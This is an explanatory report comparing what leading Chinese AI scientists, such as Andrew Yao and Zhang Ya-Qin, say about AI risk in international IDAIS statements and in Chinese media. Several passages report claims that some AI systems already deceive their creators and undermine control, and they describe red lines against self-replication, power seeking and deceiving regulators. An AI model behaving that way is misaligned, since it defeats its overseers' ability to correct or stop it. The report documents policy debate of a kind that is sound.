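# What leading Chinese AI scientists say about AI risk at home and in international statements

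## The scientists, the Chinese media and the word for safety

In March 2025 Zhang Ya-Qin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the greatest risk in AI development was "fragmentation" of the field by geopolitics, and that the technical risks were "manageable challenges" (*AI ushers in fourth industrial revolution*, 2025). That July, in Shanghai, he signed an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) statement that some AI systems already show a "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

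Zhang is one of a small group of senior Chinese figures who have signed international warnings about advanced AI since 2023. They signed several of these at IDAIS, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The warnings cover loss of control (失控), when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future. In China, the same people lecture, sit on official committees and talk to newspapers that the Communist Party owns or directs. In these settings, some speak mainly about industry, national opportunity and "security", while others repeat the warnings.

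Foreign analysts disagree about how much agreement these statements reflect. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) found "mounting evidence" that China shares the worry about catastrophic risk. A year later Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, wrote of an "imagined convergence" and argued that Chinese officials use the same vocabulary for political control. Much of the dispute is about who was speaking, in which outlet, and what they meant by the Chinese word for safety.

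### The people

Chinese professors carry more weight in AI policy than American ones. Sheehan writes that company executives often dominate the American debate, whereas in China academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, describe academics as main channels for policy ideas and add that university presidents are generally party officials. A professor's newspaper interview can therefore also serve as advice to the state, which is usually the professor's employer.

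Eight names recur in the record. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped found IDAIS, and both signed the declaration of its fifth meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, reports that the government gave him its Friendship Award, the highest honour for foreign experts. Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang have both chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, both laboratories have state backing and anchor their cities' AI industries. Xue Lan and Fu Ying are not AI scientists. IDAIS introduces them as governance experts, and their statements are better evidence about policy than about AI's capabilities.

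| Person | Post | Field | Ties to the state or industry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (姚期智) | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences | Computer science; Turing Award winner | Public letter of praise from Xi Jinping; graduates of his "Yao Class" lead AI start-ups | Singer and colleagues |
| Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) | Chair professor and founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) | AI and its industrial uses | Former president of the internet company Baidu; earlier at Microsoft | IDAIS, Tsinghua AIR |
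| Zeng Yi (曾毅) | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Brain-inspired AI, AI ethics | Member of the national AI governance committee; former member of a UN advisory body on AI | Singer and colleagues |
| Xue Lan (薛澜) | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua; head of its Institute for AI International Governance | Technology policy | Outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet | Singer and colleagues |
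| Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) | Professor at Peking University; chairman of BAAI | Computer science | Heads a state-backed laboratory | Logogram |
| Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) | Founding chairman of BAAI | Computer science | First chairman of the same laboratory; foreign member of the US National Academy of Engineering | IDAIS |
| Zhou Bowen (周伯文) | Director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI research | Heads a state-backed laboratory; formerly at IBM and the online retailer JD.com | Logogram |
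| Fu Ying (傅莹) | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Diplomacy | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | Singer and colleagues |

None of the eight is a dissident. Several know foreign audiences well. Yao spent thirty years at American universities before returning to China in 2004, and Zhou worked for IBM in the United States for over a decade. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng also helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. When these four give warnings abroad, they can be engaging in national diplomacy as well as expressing personal opinions. Singer and colleagues think that the experts behind the association appear genuinely concerned about catastrophe, and that the government backed them largely because it wanted to take part in the international discussion.

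### The outlets

All Chinese media outlets work under party supervision, but some are much closer to the party than others. China Central Television (CCTV), the national broadcaster, belongs to a media group that answers to the party's Central Propaganda Department. People's Daily is the official newspaper of the party's Central Committee. The Center for Strategic Translation calls the newspaper the "loudest bullhorn" of the propaganda system in *Integrating Development and Security*, its annotated translation of a People's Daily essay.

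Analysts read People's Daily for policy signals. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety without specifying the dangers, and an official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote an article in People's Daily calling for research on "frontier safety technology". Sheehan read the article as a more explicit reference to the risks of the most advanced models.

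Global Times is a tabloid owned by the People's Daily. It is louder in tone than its parent and has a separate English edition. The Paper (澎湃新闻), an online news site founded in 2014, belongs to a state-owned Shanghai media group, so it answers directly to the city's party authorities. It became known for long reports and investigations. These four, along with the news agency Xinhua, count as state media, meaning outlets that the party-state owns or directs.

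Commercial technology accounts on WeChat, the messaging app on which many Chinese people also read articles, are the furthest from the party. Private companies run accounts such as AI Era (新智元) to attract readers and advertising, though the platform and the internet regulator can delete what they publish. These accounts publish many foreign arguments about AI but cut parts of them. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, a study in AI Frontiers of how Chinese sources retold four Western essays, found that only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four. One translation, by a headhunting firm, replaced "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, with "large state entities". In these cases, the cuts removed references to China's politics and its rivalry with America from articles about the danger and promise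 of AI.

Differences in how tightly outlets are controlled help to distinguish a ban from a preference. If a warning circulates on WeChat but never reaches the evening news, nobody has forbidden it outright, though producers or officials may think it unimportant or unhelpful. A warning that appears nowhere, from CCTV down to the technology accounts, is much more likely to have been censored.

### Anquan

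English speakers usually distinguish safety, the prevention of harm in general, from security, which implies an adversary. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* gives aviation as an example of safety and airport checks as an example of security. Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for both. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning unclear, because anquan can refer to catastrophic risk, the cybersecurity of AI models, or "content security", which means keeping politically sensitive material out of their output.

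English reports of a speech by Premier Li Qiang translate anquan differently. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Li called for wider consensus on balancing development and anquan. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, translates this as "development and safety". The AFP report on SpaceDaily has "development and security", and Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025), a Reuters story, opens with "security risks". Readers of the newsletter could place Li close to the scientists of IDAIS, while those who saw only the agency reports might think of hackers and rival states.

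Translating anquan as "safety" can also hide what the word covers. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI anquan, which some Western analysts took as a sign of consensus with foreign developers about catastrophic risk. Colville of the China Media Project compared the pledge with technical standards that China's internet regulator released the following March, with input from ten of the seventeen companies. The standards require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and list 31 main risks. Some of these risks match international practice, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability".

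Context sometimes makes the word's meaning clear. The party's July 2024 call for AI oversight appears in a passage on public safety, near disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while concerns about AI-generated content are in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that the drafters meant large-scale threats to the public rather than unwelcome content. This is a good argument, but it doesn't establish whether they were thinking of machines that escape control.

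"Controllable" (可控) is ambiguous in the same way as anquan. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the July 2026 World AI Conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Nankai University renders Xi's demand at that conference in English as AI that is "secure and controllable", which could have any of these meanings. But Xi also spoke of "loss of control", for the first known time in connection with AI specifically, and Arcesati thinks this phrase probably means AI systems that go wrong by themselves. When scientists speak about risk, anquan alone therefore deserves little weight, and explicit references to machines escaping human control or to human extinction deserve much more.

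### Development and safety as an official formula

Anquan also appears in a slogan that officials repeat constantly, 统筹发展和安全 ("coordinate development and safety", or "and security"). Xi introduced it in a 2014 speech on foreign affairs, after three decades in which the party had put growth first. The Center for Strategic Translation says that economic planners kept calling development the "first priority" for years, and that no five-year plan gave the new phrase its own section until 2021. Chen Wenqing, then minister of state security, explained the idea in People's Daily by comparing development and security to the two wheels of a cart. According to an official text in Sinocism's *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, the party has since made it a binding principle for the next five-year plan too.

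The slogan began as a doctrine about state security, and AI policy inherited it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI call for equal emphasis on development and security, but in practice a speaker can favor either one. Policy advisers like to quote an older party line, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", to make anquan an argument for speed. Zhou Bowen instead uses the formula to complain that safety work lags behind. His "45-degree law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a 45-degree line on a graph. Concordia AI reports that an official from the state planning commission publicly praised the law in 2025. Evidently, a warning that fits the formula can reach officials, but a scientist who only repeats the formula reveals almost nothing about what he or she fears.

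### Three explanations and what each predicts

If a scientist signs a warning about catastrophe and then talks to a Chinese newspaper about growth, the obvious explanation is censorship. An editor may have cut the warning, an official may have forbidden it, or the scientist may have self-censored, leaving it out for fear of consequences without being ordered to. The Logogram essay assumes that savvy experts generally keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and that prominent people sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but also that experts have considerable leeway where the leadership has not yet settled its line. If censorship explains the gap, the topic should be missing from all controlled outlets, whoever is speaking. One plain warning of extinction in People's Daily would seriously weaken this explanation, though it would not rule out a narrower taboo, such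 as one on criticism of China's own laboratories.

Speakers can tailor their remarks to an audience without acting out of fear. They choose topics that will interest their listeners, such as business at a business forum. CnAISDA's name is a small example. It puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese, which Singer and colleagues suspect is deliberate. If this explanation is right, scientists should emphasize different things to different audiences without contradicting themselves. They might leave out a danger when speaking at home, but they would not deny it. Zhang's phrase "manageable challenges" is a borderline case, since a danger can be grave and still manageable if people act in time.

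The remaining possibility is that scientists say different things because they believe different things. If so, they should also disagree when nothing is at stake, such as in an anonymous survey. Disagreement in front of a single audience is weaker evidence but still useful, because every speaker faces the same limits and the same listeners. Sheehan reports that at the 2024 World AI Conference, Gao Wen of Peking University described artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for urgently shifting research toward safety. Neither a ban on the topic nor a change of audience explains this disagreement.

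All three explanations could apply at once, or one could fit Zhang and another Yao. Vanity may also play a part. The Logogram essay calls it plausible that some experts take up AI safety largely to join a global class of "farsighted technical visionaries". It considers it unlikely that the warnings are mainly a show for foreigners, because most of those it cites come from Chinese-language platforms, many from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences.

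### Comparing like with like

The fairest test is to compare what a scientist tells a foreign audience with what the same scientist tells a Chinese audience, on the same question and at about the same time. Timing matters because the official line changes. If a scientist was guarded in a 2023 interview and bold in a speech in late 2026, after Xi had spoken publicly of loss of control, the difference might reflect only a change in what had become normal to say. The kind of text matters too. A group negotiates each IDAIS consensus statement, so the text may not match the emphasis of any one signatory. A scientist's interview at home is therefore better compared with their own speech abroad than with a statement they signed.

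Comparing statements by different scientists can show a gap between home and abroad that doesn't exist, if the people who sign statements abroad are not the people who usually comment at home. Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, have both briefed the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, on AI. Neither appears among the signatories that IDAIS lists for its first four meetings. Comparing Yao's signature with Gao's lecture would make Chinese scientists seem more alarmed abroad than at home, even though neither man had changed his message.

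"Abroad" here has to mean the intended audience rather than the place. Two of the five IDAIS meetings took place in China, in Beijing in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025, and according to IDAIS, the participants at both presented their statement to senior Chinese officials. The statements still count as foreign-facing because they are addressed to the world. Zhang's March 2025 interview appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, but in an English-language edition that serves mostly foreign readers, so it is weak evidence of what Zhang tells the Chinese public.

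## The statements Chinese scientists have signed

The warnings in the five IDAIS statements differ. The word "existential" appears in the first two, from Oxford and Beijing, but not in those from Venice and London. The Shanghai signatories wrote about AI systems that already deceive their makers, while the London signatories wrote mostly about criminals and terrorists who use AI. Comparing a scientist's signature with what they say at home therefore requires checking which statement they signed.

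### Oxford, October 2023

More than twenty scientists and governance experts met for three days at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) published their joint statement in a press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

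The signatories said that users could easily get round the safety filters of existing systems, and that AI might soon be good enough to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". Taking these dangers together, they believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

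They asked governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Developers of the most advanced models would have to accept independent audits. If a system crossed an agreed red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. The signatories also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund independent safety research in at least the same proportion.

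Nineteen people signed. Four of them held posts in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang.

### Beijing, March 2024

Five months later a larger group met in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says in its first sentence that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The signatories named two sources of danger, misuse and loss of control, and wrote that both could grow greatly as machines approach or surpass human intelligence. They pointed to a precedent in the Cold War, when cooperation among scientists and governments helped avert a nuclear catastrophe.

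They then proposed five red lines:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Exact copies count, and so do new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: a system must not act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
- Assisting weapon development: a system must not make anyone substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
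- Cyberattacks: a system must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- Deception: a system must not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross any of the other lines.

Enforcing the rest of the list depends on the ban on deception, because a test for power seeking or weapons knowledge is useless if the system can hide what it would do. The signatories did not define how much power is undue or how much help with weapons is substantial. They left that to research on measurement, which they wanted done before there was any real chance of a system crossing a line.

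The signatories' plan for enforcement was more demanding than the red lines themselves. They wanted governments to immediately register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross a red line. The signatories also repeated the demand for a third of research budgets. Their most ambitious proposal was to give countries access to global markets only if an international audit finds that their domestic AI rules meet a common standard. Fu Ying, the former diplomat, signed the statement even though this would let outsiders judge Chinese regulation. That suggests she did not sign just for show, since diplomats who do so usually prefer a text that is less demanding of their own government.

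More than half of the signatories that IDAIS lists for Beijing, 13 of 25, work in China. They include everyone in the table of people above except Zhou Bowen, as well as Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Zhang and Li endorsed a spending target that would have applied to their own employers, though signing did not commit either company to it.

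### Venice, September 2024

The Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), focuses more on institutions than on danger. A global public good benefits every country whether or not it contributed, so no single country has enough reason to provide it alone. But the signatories also warned that loss of human control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic "for all of humanity", and that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control advanced AI systems.

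They made three proposals, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) reproduces in both languages. National safety authorities should agree on emergency preparations, including model registration, incident reports and "tripwires" that set off a planned response. Before releasing a model above a given level of capability, its developer should present a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. An independent research programme should develop ways for one country to check another's claims about its AI. They kept the Beijing red lines as limits that developers would have to show they would not cross, but weakened the demand for a third of research budgets to "a significant fraction" of global spending.

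The signatories also asked states to keep safety research apart from their "geostrategic competition" over AI capabilities. Zhang Ya-Qin made a similar point to Global Times six months later, when he called geopolitical fragmentation the greatest risk. His interview overlaps more with the statements he signed than the Oxford or Beijing statement alone would suggest.

Twelve of the Venice signatories worked in China. Newcomers included Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi took part remotely.

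### Shanghai, July 2025

The Shanghai statement narrowed the subject to deception and made a claim about present systems rather than future ones. The signatories wrote that some systems "today already" show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Capability means that a system can do this if someone sets it up to, and propensity means that it tends to do so when it has the chance. IDAIS reports that the statement contains several examples and case studies of such behaviour.

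According to Gu (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, an article on the Chinese-language website of Global Times, the signatories reasoned that since existing systems deceive their developers, systems cleverer than people may one day escape human control or fall into the hands of criminals, with catastrophic results. Gu describes this step with the verb 推测, "to surmise", which is fair because an experiment in which a model misleads its testers does not show that the model could escape their control. But the evidence makes the worry less speculative than it was at Oxford, where the signatories could only point to systems that did not yet exist.

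They made three demands:

- Governments should require safety assurance from developers: rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring both before and after release.
- Countries should agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.
- Researchers should develop systems that are "safe by design", with safety built in from the start instead of added afterwards.

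The Beijing red lines were a list of forbidden conduct. The Shanghai signatories added verification, asking for red lines whose breach an outsider could detect. That is a harder technical problem, mainly because of deception.

Yao and Fu Ying signed. Neither IDAIS nor Gu names Zhang Ya-Qin among those at the meeting, so his signature on this text is unconfirmed. Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen attended. The hosts included Zhou's laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean.

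### London, April 2026

By the time the group met at the Royal Society in London, its most urgent worry was people using AI to attack others. Tsinghua AIR published the full text of the group's statement in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories wrote that, on current trends, individuals and groups with very little capacity of their own would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They said frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Biological attacks were "not far behind", they wrote, because AI had overtaken experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

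To reduce cyber risks, the signatories called on governments to harden hospitals, power grids and water systems, build their own capacity to evaluate frontier models, and agree with developers on thresholds for delaying a release. They also called on developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models, so that the defenders can repair flaws before attackers find them. To reduce biological risks, they wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and limits on who may use the most dangerous biological models and data.

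The signatories wrote that delay mattered most for "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and whose release nobody can reverse. China's leading laboratories publish many of their models in this form. Tsinghua University publicised the statement and reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed it. Making this demand would have been awkward for them if criticism of Chinese developers were taboo.

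The statement mentioned loss of control only in its closing paragraph, where the signatories called the trouble in cybersecurity a warning for biology and for later risks, "including loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems". They kept the older concern but no longer argued for it or made demands specific to it. The change could simply reflect events, since AI had advanced most visibly in hacking. It also made the statement easier for governments to accept. Every government wants to stop terrorists and lone attackers, and in Chinese that threat falls under anquan in the sense of security, which officials already discuss freely.

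### Who signed what

The table uses CHAI's list for Oxford and IDAIS's lists for Beijing and Venice. For the two later meetings, in Shanghai and London, it uses accounts by IDAIS, Gu and Tsinghua University. "No" means the person is not on the list. An empty cell under Shanghai or London does not mean the person declined to sign.

| Person | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 |
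|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Signed | Signed | Signed | | Signed |
| Zeng Yi | Signed | Signed | Signed | | |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Signed | Signed | Signed | | |
| Fu Ying | No | Signed | Signed | Signed | |
| Xue Lan | No | Signed | Signed | Attended | |
| Huang Tiejun | No | Signed | No | | |
| Zhou Bowen | No | No | No | Attended | |
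| Wang Zhongyuan, director of BAAI | No | Signed | Signed | | |
| Yang Yaodong, Peking University | No | Signed | Signed | | |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | No | No | Signed | | |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | No | Signed | No | | |
| Li Hang, ByteDance | No | Signed | No | | |

Few Chinese scientists have signed consistently. Yao is the only one with a documented signature on all five texts, and Zhang Ya-Qin, his fellow founder, has documented signatures on four. The heads of the large state-backed laboratories have signed some texts but not others, and the company signatures date from 2024.

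### The Chinese versions

IDAIS publishes each statement up to Shanghai in Chinese and English, and Tsinghua AIR carries an official Chinese translation of the London text. If the organisers had wanted to keep the alarming parts from Chinese readers, they could have done so most easily in translation.

The Chinese translation of the Beijing statement's comparison with the Cold War has almost the same meaning as the English and describes the danger no less strongly. "In the depths of the Cold War" becomes 在过去冷战最激烈的时候, "when the Cold War was at its fiercest". "Thermonuclear catastrophe" is translated exactly, as 热核灾难. The catastrophe that "could arise from unprecedented technology" becomes the disaster that such technology "may bring" (可能带来). The one small change is that "coordination" becomes 合作, "cooperation", which is vaguer and friendlier.

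For Shanghai, the organisers chose to display different lines in the two languages. The English side of the IDAIS website highlights the sentence about systems that already undermine control. The Chinese line beside it is 确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,以保障人类福祉 ("ensure the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems, to safeguard human wellbeing"). It has no counterpart to "undermine" or "today already", and it presents control as a goal, not as something already under attack. Someone who only glances at the page would see a finding in English but an aspiration in Chinese. The Chinese presentation is milder, but it is hardly concealment, because within days Gu told Global Times readers about the deception, the loss of control (失控) and the "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险).

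Gu's article softens the earlier Beijing statement. It describes the red lines as a call to prevent abuse of the technology by putting a 紧箍咒 on the industry, the spell that tightens the Monkey King's headband in the novel *Journey to the West*. Three of the five lines are about what an AI system might do by itself, so abuse by people is a poor description of them.

The Oxford, Venice and London texts allow a closer check, since all three are available in full in both languages. These are the clearest differences in force:

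| Statement | English | Chinese, with literal meaning | The Chinese is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | AI "may pose an existential risk" | 将对全人类构成生存性风险, "will pose an existential risk to all humanity" | Stronger |
| Oxford | AI could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions" | 破坏或削弱现有的社会机制, "damage or weaken existing social mechanisms" | Weaker |
| Oxford | Developers "should demonstrate" safety "to regulators' satisfaction" | 必须, "must", in order to obtain 批准, "approval" | Stronger |
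| Venice | Many experts believe advanced AI "will arrive imminently" | 到来会更快, "will arrive sooner" | Weaker |
| Venice | Testing before release is "not sufficient" | 远不够充分, "far from sufficient" | Stronger |
| London | "Some damage is now likely" | 已难以避免, "already hard to avoid" | Stronger |
| London | "significant damage is likely in the coming year" | 可能造成重大损害, "may cause major damage" | Slightly weaker |
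| London | "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" | 数千亿美元 and 数千万条生命, "hundreds of billions of dollars" and "tens of millions of lives" | Lower on money, higher on lives |

Some of the changes weaken the English and others strengthen it, and most look accidental. The London figures are surely a slip. 可能 can mean either "may" or "likely", so it blurs the distinction between them. Only the change to the Oxford phrase about institutions might have a political reason. "Disempower existing institutions" could include a government, whereas few Chinese readers would think of the Communist Party as a "social mechanism", the wording in the Chinese version. This one case is weak evidence that the translators were being cautious, especially as they strengthened the far more dramatic claim about existential risk in the next sentence.

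Translation can't explain the disappearance of "existential" after Beijing either, because the word is missing from both the English and Chinese texts from Venice and London. The Chinese text of the Oxford statement, which uses 生存性风险 ("existential risk"), appeared on the website of Zhang Ya-Qin's institute at a state university.

### Officials as an audience

On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists also presented the red lines in person to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, names Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, among them. The discussion covered existential risk, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. A news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* took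 the presence of officials at the meeting as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". In Shanghai, the scientists again met senior officials and technology executives, and presented the statement on deception.

This behaviour suggests that the statements were not meant only for foreigners. Scientists who wanted credit abroad without attention at home would have had every reason to keep such texts from the officials who control their funding and promotions. The meetings also suggest that there is no complete ban, at least in private.

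They are weaker evidence about the officials. The accounts of the officials' reaction come from the organisers, who don't name them, and an official can show enthusiasm in a meeting without committing to anything. Being allowed to brief a ministry also doesn't mean being allowed to alarm the public, because a government may well want to hear about a danger privately and prefer to keep it out of the news.

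### The open letters

Some of the same scientists have also signed shorter, blunter texts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Zeng Yi signed it. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed that statement.

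In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are among the Chinese signatories. The proposal goes well beyond the IDAIS statements, whose signatories wanted conditions on the development of powerful AI but never asked for a general ban.

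Another appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, took up the language of the Beijing meeting. Its *Individual Signatories* lists Tang Jie, as founder of Z.ai (the name Zhipu now uses abroad), and Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, among the initial signatories. Zeng Yi wrote in a comment for the call that "it takes the World to save ourselves and our next generations".

The organisers write these letters, and scientists decide whether to sign without negotiating the text. The statement on extinction is one short sentence, so a signatory can't later say they signed because of some other part of it.

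### What a signature shows

People who attend these meetings do not have to sign the statements. Tsinghua AIR reports that only some of the participants at Oxford signed. A signature therefore shows at least that the person found the wording acceptable and was willing to let colleagues, employers and officials see their name on it. Yao signed five statements in two and a half years and Zhang Ya-Qin signed at least four, so they are unlikely to have signed just to be polite.

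However, the wording they accepted is broad. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one percent and someone who puts it at fifty could both sign a sentence saying that AI "may" pose an existential risk. The Beijing statement ends with the hopeful claim that research and prudent governance together "could mitigate most of the risks from AI". Zhang Ya-Qin's remark about "manageable challenges" is compatible with that claim, but harder to reconcile with the Shanghai claim that some systems already work against their makers' control.

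Institutional motives make some of the other signatures harder to interpret. Huang Tiejun chairs BAAI, a partner in the Beijing meeting, and he signed only the Beijing statement out of the first three. The chairman of a host organisation would need a strong reason not to sign. Zeng Yi had no such obligation at Venice, but he joined remotely and signed. A missing signature is even weaker evidence of someone's views, since people miss conferences for many reasons, and BAAI's director signed at Venice when its chairman did not.

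In the Oxford press release, some signatories' remarks also differ in emphasis from the statement itself. As CHAI quotes them, Russell said that developers who can't demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop", while Zhang asked governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research and Yao asked the world to work together. Neither Chinese scientist mentions extinction or loss of control in these quotes, although both were speaking to a foreign audience about a statement they had just signed. The organisers may have trimmed longer remarks.

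## Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan before foreign and Chinese audiences

Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan have both discussed AI risk under their own names, in English and in Chinese. The starkest warnings found for this report from each man are in Chinese.

### Zhang in English

Abroad, the texts Zhang has signed are more alarming than his interviews. He signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from 2023 about the risk of extinction. He and Xue wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with Yao, Bengio and some twenty others. The paper, published in the American journal *Science* in May 2024, warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Zhang among the Chinese scientists behind the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

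A search found no interviews that Zhang gave to foreign outlets between 2024 and 2026. The nearest substitutes are English-language reports by Chinese organisations, including the financial news service Yicai. In March 2024 Yicai covered Zhang's speech to the China Development Forum, an annual meeting in Beijing of officials, business leaders and scholars. Zhang said the risk from AI models was still manageable but would rise quickly once AI moved into machines and living bodies. He wanted developers to spend 10 percent of their funds on studying risk.

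Two years later, a few weeks after Zhang signed the London statement, Ge (2026) interviewed him for the same service in *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*. They talked mostly about robots, driverless cars and how Chinese companies should expand overseas. Zhang said that if AI agents or robots gained access to financial networks, nuclear power stations or electricity grids, technical failures could have "catastrophic consequences". He also named misuse and social disruption as risks. He did not mention extinction or AI systems resisting their developers.

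### The Global Times interview

The Chinese text of Zhang's March 2025 interview is better evidence of what he tells people at home than the English text. Chen's *中国工程院院士张亚勤在博鳌接受《环球时报》专访* reports a conversation with Zhang at the Boao Forum for Asia, a political and business conference.

Zhang predicts that robots may outnumber people in ten years, because by then a robot will cost about as much as a mobile phone. He says people may work only two or three days a week. He also says that silicon-based life will merge with carbon-based life, and that a person's IQ might be 1,200 instead of 120.

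Zhang defines AGI as AI that surpasses more than 95 percent of people at the vast majority of tasks. He expects it to arrive in three stages over 15 to 20 years. Large models would reach human level in conversation, images and video within about five years, and humanoid robots and other physical systems would follow within about ten. The third stage, connecting AI to living bodies through brain-computer interfaces, would take the full 15 to 20. His date for AGI is distant partly because his definition is unusually broad. The software that most worries the IDAIS signatories belongs largely to the first stage, which Zhang expected by about 2030.

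He says China was a follower or a bystander in the first three industrial revolutions but has a chance to lead the fourth, driven by AI, because of its national strength, talent and internet infrastructure.

Risk comes up in the last section, headed "'AI isolation' is a major current risk". Zhang says that dangers accumulate as the most advanced models improve, and the article lists deepfakes, "hallucination" (false output that a model presents as fact) and harmful information. He adds, "From now on, we should take AI risk as seriously as nuclear weapons." When Chen asks what the greatest risk in AI's current development is, Zhang names "AI isolation" (AI隔离), in which the world's AI splits into separate systems. He blames countries that use geopolitics to divide the field and says that China has always been open to cooperation. He says of technical risks that "these are all problems that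 can be overcome".

The passages on risk, including Chen's question, take up about 320 of the article's roughly 2,870 Chinese characters, or 11 percent. Including the section heading and Chen's summary of a forum session on governance raises the share to 16 percent. Passages on the dangers of the technology itself, excluding those on AI isolation, make up only 5 percent. The last section makes up 30 percent of the article, but almost half of that section is about cheaper technology, open-source models and cooperation in Asia.

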